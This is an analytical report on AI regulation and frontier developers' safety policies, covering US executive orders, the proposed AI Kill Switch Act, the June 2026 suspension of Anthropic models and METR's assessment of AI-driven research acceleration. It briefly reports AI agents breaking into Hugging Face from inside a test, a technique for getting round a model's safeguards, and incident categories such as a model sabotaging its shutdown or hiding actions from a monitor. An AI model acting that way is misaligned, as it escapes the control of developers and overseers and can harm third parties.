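President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety five months after the extinction statement, which was fast. But a later president can rescind an executive order, and Trump did so on the day he returned to office. More than 16 months passed before he signed a successor order.

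By the spring of 2026, some of Trump's own officials were considering strict oversight of AI. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, floated vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. The draft order that reached Trump in May was milder. It proposed a voluntary review in which the government would get 90 days with a new model. The White House invited technology executives to the signing but canceled it hours beforehand. The cancellation followed phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. Trump said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

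Twelve days later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with the 90 days cut to 30. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", and a framework through which developers could voluntarily submit them for review. The order provided no new money and focused on cybersecurity, whereas the 2023 order had focused more on making AI itself safe. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

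Congress could pass a more durable law. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three AI bills from senators: Kennedy's kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. None had a date for a vote.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the House's own AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It was still pending on 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the newly elected Congress takes over. Democrats will then control both chambers. Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened, but AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties overlap (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

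### What the Kill Switch Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

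After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company subject to an order could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

This would be binding in the sense used here, because no developer could rewrite it. But the emergency power could be used only after an incident. Qualifying incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage against its developer's intentions. A company's warning that its next model might do these things would not trigger the power.

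The bill also excludes whatever happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, so lawyers could argue about whether the bill would have covered the most famous incident of the year. The same doubt applies to the EU's Act. On a plain reading, the American bill also leaves out models that a developer uses only internally, because it defines the companies it covers by what they make available to others. It might therefore not cover a model that designs its successors inside the company.

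How slow all this is depends on what one compares it with. Set against OpenAI's average of 40 days between upgrades, the government delays look like this:

| Period | Days | Release intervals of 40 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between the rescinded US order and its successor | 498 | 12 |
| EU postponement of rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 487 | 12 |
| Between the EU's duties for advanced models and the power to enforce them | 365 | 9 |
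| Review window in the draft US order | 90 | 2 |
| Time to write rules under the Kill Switch Act, once passed | 90 | 2 |
| Review window in the signed US order | 30 | Less than 1 |

The 30-day window is the only one that fits between two releases, and it is voluntary.

### Twelve June

In one case the US government moved faster than any developer. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Fable 5, a similar model with added safeguards, for wider use. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

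The government could do this in an afternoon because it already had the legal tool. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on export control regulations, which let the Commerce Department impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but no government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but far from certain. Using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as exporting it, so the House passed a bill in January that would count it as an export.

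The two sides disagreed about the facts. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something like a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) counters that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. It adds that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. By the company's reckoning, the same standard applied to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. (Some of the people whom Anthropic's warnings have frightened would probably not object.)

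On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again with restricted access, and on 30 June it removed all the controls. Chatham House points out that the ban had also shut out cyber defenders in allied countries, who were presumably among those the government most wanted to have such a model.

So a government can recognize a problem, decide on an order, bring it into force and enforce it within a few days if it has an existing power, a single target and a specific complaint. But here the government saved time by skipping the steps meant to make regulation fair and accurate. Nobody outside knew what standard Anthropic had failed, and the control lasted only 18 days. An order like this is binding while it lasts, but it gives other developers no standard to follow.

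OpenAI, the next developer, seems to have learned from this. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, which leans left, calls this licensing in all but name. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute on the free-market right, says the Fable letter was exactly the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. The Foundation for American Innovation had expected this outcome since the order was signed, according to its *What Should Be Done* (2026). When groups this far apart agree, they are probably right. If so, the speed of US regulation depends partly on how much discretion one is willing to give the president.

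### The case for waiting

Delay also has a respectable defense. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much of the economy has been built around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

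Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written about a related "pacing problem", in which technologies develop ever faster while legislatures, agencies and courts have, if anything, become slower. ("Pacing" here doesn't mean deliberately slowing AI down.) Lawmakers also tend to write laws as if the technology won't change. The pacing problem is a reason for governments to hurry, but Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to expect that they will regulate the wrong things if they do.

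Amodei says this was why Anthropic asked only for transparency in earlier years, when the risks were still vague. Drawing on the company's experience with its own safety policy, he writes that if a developer fixes a list of requirements in advance, ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a statute, but that also keeps the policy from binding the company.

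*How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) describes state lawmakers in Utah and Washington who wanted companion chatbots to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they were talking to an AI. There was little evidence that this would help, and users might learn to ignore notices, including important ones. Frazier wants laws to include data gathering and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless lawmakers renew it.

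The EU's experience partly supports this view. Its lawmakers had to amend the AI Act before a large part of it had begun to apply, and they apparently didn't make clear what should happen when a model escapes from a test. But the amendment took only eight months, so mistakes in a statute can be corrected. The Kill Switch Act would have officials update its definitions every year. The argument against early rules is therefore strongest when the rules are detailed and permanent, and much weaker against a duty to report incidents or a power to stop a release while someone checks it.

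By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought governments should wait. He proposed that outside testers check every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Six days after Rozenshtein's article quoted this proposal against Amodei, Anthropic's models were still offline.

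### How much waiting is worth

Uncertainty is usually a reason to wait before taking an irreversible step, and a small calculation can show how strong a reason it is. Suppose a developer is considering whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run the model themselves. Publishing earns the developer 10 now. Later it earns 20 more with probability 0.8, or costs 100 with probability 0.2 because the model turns out to be dangerous. Publishing now is worth:

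10 + (0.8 × 20) − (0.2 × 100) = 6

Publishing now is worth 6, which is better than nothing, so a developer that thinks it must publish now or never will publish. If it can instead hold the weights until it knows whether the model is safe, it gives up the immediate 10 and publishes only a safe model, which is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16. Waiting is better by 10, even though the model is probably safe.

Competition can destroy this advantage. Say there is a chance q that a rival publishes a similar model first. The developer then gains nothing and still suffers the expected harm of 20, so holding is worth:

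16(1 − q) − 20q = 16 − 36q

That falls below 6 once q exceeds about 28%. If the chance of a rival publishing is 3% in any month, q passes 28% in the eleventh month. The developer should wait only if it expects to learn the truth within about ten months, which is less than the year the EU allowed between the start of the duties and their enforcement.

The calculation also assumes that the developer cares about all of the harm. A developer that expects to bear less than half of the harm does better to publish immediately, even without a rival. At exactly half, publishing immediately and waiting are both worth 16.

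A government can help with both problems. Liability makes the developer count more of the harm, and a temporary ban on everyone's releases lowers q. A mistaken temporary ban also does fairly little damage, because the government can lift it, as the Commerce Department did in June, whereas nobody can undo a release.

### What closes in the meantime

Weights are the clearest example of an option that disappears, but there are others:

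- Published weights are out for good. A shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act could reach the company that trained a model, but not a copy on a stranger's computer.
- Investment creates commitments. Anthropic's computing agreements were cheaper to avoid than they would be to break, and every supplier and lender now has a reason to oppose a slowdown.
- Once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on AI, turning it off is itself a danger. The Kill Switch Act tells officials to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and to consider moving operations to backup systems. Investors also come to depend on AI. Fable 5 had been out for three days when the government suspended it, yet Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US industry.
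- A lead can be spent on caution only while it exists. The closed developers' lead over open-weight models is less than a year, so a rule that takes a year to enforce may arrive after it has gone.
- Human control of AI research may be the most important item here, and it is the hardest to date. Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. If it also starts choosing the experiments and designing its successors, the staff may no longer understand the work well enough to tell a regulator what to check, or to notice when they should stop.

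Some of these losses are partial. Chips wear out, contracts end, and a government can always find a large data center because it uses as much electricity as a power station produces. Governments also gain some options over time, but few unless they prepare. Preparation gave the US government a classified way to test models for hacking ability, which didn't exist in 2023, and gave the EU staff whose job is to question developers.

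### Did the warnings change policy?

Warnings have reached officials. On 4 August 2026 the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Statement* (2026) cited "serious warnings from the people building them" as a reason for mandatory rules, and backed the July letter from developers' employees. But the next sentence mentioned the AI models that had recently hacked real organizations, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings would have achieved without the hacking.

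Biden's order on AI came only five months after the 2023 extinction statement, which suggests the statement had some influence. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and the EU had been working on its AI law for two years. The statement probably did more to make officials think about catastrophe than to make them act. It also did not protect the order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025 although developers were still giving the same warnings.

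The June 2026 order has a clearer origin. The Center for American Progress traces it to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was dangerously good at hacking, and a new policy followed this developer's warning within two months. But Amodei says years of warnings had failed to persuade people who looked only at what AI could do at the time. Mythos persuaded them because it could already hack at a dangerous level. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April too. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as the disputed technique, officials would probably have faced the problem by the summer even without the warning, which may have gained them a few months.

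Lieu and Moran had probably written the Kill Switch Act before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill carries a drafting date of 13 July, ten days before they introduced it, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the introduction came days after the disclosure. If so, the bill was ready because of long-standing worries about AI, and the break-in drew attention to it.

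Overall, the most plausible pattern seems to be that warnings influence which policies officials prepare, and incidents influence when they use them. This is useful, but it works poorly for any danger whose first serious incident would leave no later chance to respond.

Voters may have more influence on AI policy from now on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that 81% of voters in his group's pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. That poll deserves somewhat less weight because it comes from an advocacy group, but Uuk cites voter surveys that also link the Democrats' victory partly to concern about AI and data centers. EU leaders hope the election result will make Washington more open to a global agreement.

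### Why people discount the warnings

In August 2026 dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a letter warning that cyberattacks by AI put hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure at risk, and that there was a "limited window" to prepare. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, they wanted governments to fund cyber defense and to give hospitals, utilities and local authorities access to capable defensive AI. Several of the signatories sell that kind of AI.

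In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, accused the companies of spending millions on lobbyists to weaken or block rules and then asking for help with dangers they had helped create. Branch argued that if the threat justifies urgent government action, it also justifies binding rules and independent oversight for the companies themselves.

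The argument about consistency is a good one, because a company that asks taxpayers to prepare for an emergency can hardly object that it is too early to regulate the cause. But the accusation of lobbying fits some signatories better than others. Anthropic had supported several state transparency laws and, two months before the letter, had asked for a federal law that would let the government block its products. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for this proposal, so Anthropic too is spending money to influence Congress, but in favor of a rule. The calls that stopped the signing in May came from Sacks and technology leaders whom Lawfare doesn't name, so one can't simply blame the companies that signed the August letter.

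Some critics suspect that developers want regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals more. Frazier takes Amodei's views seriously but advises skepticism, since Anthropic's fast-rising value gives Amodei a large stake in the outcome. High compliance costs and vague safety standards can favor established companies. Amodei answers that the laws he supports exempt small developers, for instance those with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier replies that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the costs.

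Both could be right. A threshold exempts small companies, but a challenger would have to start paying for tests just as it was about to catch up with the leaders. But if Anthropic meant its warnings to handicap its rivals, the plan had worked badly by June 2026, when the government took Anthropic's two best models off the market and left GPT-5.5 on sale. Self-interest probably does more to explain which rules a developer asks for than whether it is worried.

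Officials have also used a developer's warnings against it. Sacks said Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" when it declined to withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that the danger was minor and that it wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". There was no published standard by which either side could prove the other wrong.

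## Written safety policies and the clauses that let developers out

Developers publish standards for their own conduct in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy was the first, and the company has published nine versions of it since September 2023. They show how its promise to pause changed as the time to pause came nearer.

### How a conditional pledge works

A conditional pledge in a safety policy has five parts. Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons are a good example:

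1. The threshold is a dangerous ability. Here it is the ability to give someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree significant help in making and using such a weapon.
2. The test is whatever the developer does to find out if a model has that ability.
3. The safeguard is what the developer must have in place if it does. Anthropic uses classifiers, which check questions and answers for dangerous content, and extra protection against theft of the model's weights.
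4. The consequence is what happens if the safeguard isn't ready. Until February 2026, Anthropic's answer was that it would not train or deploy the model.
5. The decider judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguard is good enough. At Anthropic this is the job of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

A developer can weaken the pledge by raising the threshold, running easier tests, accepting lesser safeguards, dropping the consequence or deciding that there is no problem. Only dropping the consequence looks like breaking a promise, but the other changes can have the same effect.

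Testing has proved harder than Anthropic expected. The company reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial, which was inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

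Anthropic has applied safeguards even when it was unsure they were required, as it did in May 2025 with the third of its "AI Safety Levels", or ASL-3. It credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, so a conditional pledge can change what a developer does. But Anthropic considered the cost of ASL-3 reasonable and expected the higher levels to be less affordable.

### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

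The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic had pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The pledge remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

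Anthropic had already loosened some details of its policy by then. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. A new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of outside users. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic relaxed each requirement at about the time it had to meet it.

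The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not meet one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked.

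In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other developers do. It separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says of the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Four things took the place of the old pledge:

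- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, for the alignment of Anthropic's models and for its safeguards and policy work. Anthropic will grade itself on them in public, but they "are not hard commitments".
- Risk reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it considers the benefits worth the risk.
- Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge it.
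- An appendix lists commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The changes since May 2025 look like this when set against the five parts of a pledge:

| Part | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | For AI research: automating entry-level work, or dramatically faster scaling | For AI research: replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress |
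| Test | An argument that the model is far enough below the threshold | An overall assessment in a risk report |
| Safeguard | ASL-3 in detail, higher levels mostly undefined | ASL-3 for weapons, mainly goals and reports for the rest |
| Consequence | No training or deployment without the safeguard | A delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too |

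Some of the smaller revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer. But the July version loosened the rule on sharing risk reports inside the company. Anthropic previously had to show the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy.

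### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt governments and rivals to act, but the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else that a threshold had been crossed. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to implement the safeguards needed for the most capable models. Anthropic cites the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which judged that protecting a model's weights from the world's best state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

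Anthropic could have kept its pledge on paper by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to reach. Few outsiders would have noticed that the safeguard was empty. Anthropic rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and the company deserves some credit for that.

The reasons for changing the policy are not equally strong. Ambiguous tests make it hard to persuade others, but Anthropic was already dealing with them on its own by applying the safeguards when in doubt. The impossibility of the safeguards is a better reason, but a promise to stop unless a difficult condition is met only matters if the developer can't meet it. Anthropic answers that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It concedes in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen". In Gan's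 model, though, restraint by one developer still reduced the danger.

### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Those decisions presumably include whether to work at Anthropic or defend it in public. Mowshowitz expects the new policy to have some influence on the company but thinks flexibility is the policy's basic design principle.

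The defense is that revising a policy openly is better than breaching it silently. Anthropic says it chose to acknowledge the problems and restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It published the new text and its reasons, so employees, customers and legislators could respond while there was still time. The old policy had always allowed the board to change it. On a strict reading, then, Anthropic withdrew the pledge before the condition was met and so didn't break it.

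This is a fair defense of the company's honesty, but it gives much less support to the idea that safety policies bind developers. It compares revising the pledge only with secretly breaking it, when Anthropic could also have kept it. If a company can withdraw a promise shortly before it comes due, the promise restrains the company only while keeping it takes little sacrifice. This is an example of Patell and Guest's power shift problem. Anthropic was criticized for the change, mostly by people who care a lot about AI safety, but the company could evidently withstand the criticism.

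### When Anthropic would still delay

The appendix on competitors describes three situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, delaying if necessary. If a competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

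The first two promises would take effect when delay would cost Anthropic the least commercially, because it would either be well ahead or be waiting alongside equally careful rivals. Anthropic does not promise to delay in the case in between, when several developers are close together and at least one is careless. That case is the most dangerous and, given how close the leading models are, also the most likely.

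The word "every" makes the second promise particularly weak, because a single competitor that isn't careful enough releases Anthropic from it. If Anthropic has four relevant competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four are is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The promise also applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors' safeguards, and competitors mostly keep that information private.

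In the assurance game between two developers, it is sensible for a company to slow down only if its rival does, and saying so in advance might encourage the rival to slow down too. This works only if the rival can tell when it has done enough to meet the condition. The appendix offers little guidance on that, since Anthropic will use its "best judgment" to decide which situation applies. The company stresses that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it already had that freedom before it adopted a policy.

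### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI published the first version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. Under the policy, OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It would then rate the model again with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or lower on this second rating, and could continue developing only those that scored high or lower.

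Version 2, from April 2025, kept two levels. A model with "high" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a "critical" one needs them during development as well. Persuasion was no longer among the areas that OpenAI tracked in this way. The new version also had a competitor clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements on four conditions:

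1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has really changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are better than nothing. The second is especially useful because outsiders can check it, while the others depend on OpenAI's own judgment. The third is also easier to meet than it sounds, because if one dangerous model is already available without safeguards, a second or third may add little to the total risk. Every developer can truthfully conclude that its own model adds little, while the industry as a whole becomes much less careful.

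The fourth condition slows this process but doesn't prevent it. If a rival's safeguards stop 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could drop to 45% and still be the more protective of the two. If the rival had a similar clause, it could then drop below 40% in response to a third company with weaker safeguards.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic's appendix commits it to delay only if its rivals behave well or are far behind. At least on paper, OpenAI's promise is stronger because it still applies when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, while Anthropic would have no duty to delay in that case.

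### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do, though less obviously. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it attached no conditions like OpenAI's.

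Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, promises that the company will stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if Meta cannot reduce the risk. This is a real commitment to stop, but the threshold depends on what rivals' models can do. A model doesn't uniquely enable something that people could already do with a rival's model, so a careless release by another developer could put Meta's own model below the threshold, and Meta would not need an escape clause to continue.

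xAI, the company behind Musk's Grok, chose numbers, which are rare in these documents. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* it aimed for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Outsiders can at least check numbers like these. The honesty target mostly shows that a measurable threshold can also be a very low bar.

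### Whether developers keep their commitments

The widest comparison of developers' promises with their conduct covers the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using only what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

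The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. This safeguard matters most for irreversible harm, because nobody can recall stolen weights. Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, so the zeros don't prove that the companies left their weights unprotected. A company may have good security and prefer not to describe it. Still, a company has little to lose by ignoring its promise if the public can't tell whether it kept it.

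Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined the wording of OpenAI's safety policy and concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which was developed to describe what an object or environment lets people do, to sort each passage by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action. They then compared the risks that the framework covers with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalog of AI risks.

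They found that the framework requests evaluations for only a small minority of the risks in the catalog, encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities, and allows OpenAI's chief executive to release more dangerous ones. The criticism of its narrow coverage is the weakest, because OpenAI meant the framework for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and deals with other problems elsewhere. The criticism about the chief executive is more serious, because the people with the most to gain from a release can decide that the safeguards are sufficient. An internal group of safety advisers makes recommendations, but management can overrule it, subject to oversight by a board committee.

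An analysis of a policy's wording can't show how a company behaves. OpenAI had the best score in one study, but its policy guarantees nothing according to the other. Both results can be right, because a developer can do things it hasn't committed to do, though it can also stop doing them.

Anthropic's new arrangement has produced some scrutiny that the old one didn't. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the company's February risk report that dealt with automated AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had invited the criticism, which was public, but the policy only requires a reviewer to comment. The company doesn't have to agree, so the criticism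 had no automatic consequence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed

The first major test of the new policy came in November 2026, over its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet this threshold is with models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress.

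Doubling the rate here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If better chips and methods normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is different, and might speed up progress by much less.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, examining whether this was happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

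METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many tests had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

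It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. The evidence isn't precise enough to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Thresholds generally have this weakness, and it gives whoever decides whether one has been met a lot of discretion.

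Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern in a race, but it also gives a company a convenient reason to withhold commercial secrets.

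A second document shows how much can depend on wording. In August Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from Anthropic's numbers that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking that the models hadn't.

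### What meeting the threshold obliged Anthropic to do

Anthropic announced its decision in its share prospectus, a document for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions. In early November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had reached the same conclusion four days earlier from METR's public report. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

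Anthropic deserves some credit for making this decision. It had revised the definition of the threshold in April and again in July, and with an estimate of 1.9 it could easily have argued that it was still below 2. Allowing expectations to count was also a good idea, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened.

The consequences were modest, as a comparison of the policy's provisions with the situation in November shows:

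| Provision in version 3.4 | Effect in November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Four projects on security, record-keeping, alignment and testing of safeguards | Apply, but the policy sets no deadline and doesn't require Anthropic to wait for them |
| Risk reports on the progress of these projects, with outside review | Apply from the next report, due by February 2027 |
| Delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Doesn't apply while rivals are close |
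| Delay if needed to match careful competitors | Applies only with strong evidence that all of them are careful |
| Much stricter safeguards recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic hasn't committed to following them alone |

Anthropic's four projects are worthwhile, but it can work on them while development continues. It plans ambitious security research, part of which it had already started by April. It wants to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behavior by people or models. It will assess its models' alignment systematically, and it aims to become better at finding holes in its safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug bounty programs combined.

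Anthropic recommends a far more demanding standard for the industry at this threshold. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by a leading state can't steal its model, that no insider, including the chief executive, can misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to hold back a model that crossed the nearest equivalent threshold until the required safeguards were in place. Under version 3.4, it has to explain in its next risk report whether it meets the recommended standard, but can continue if it doesn't.

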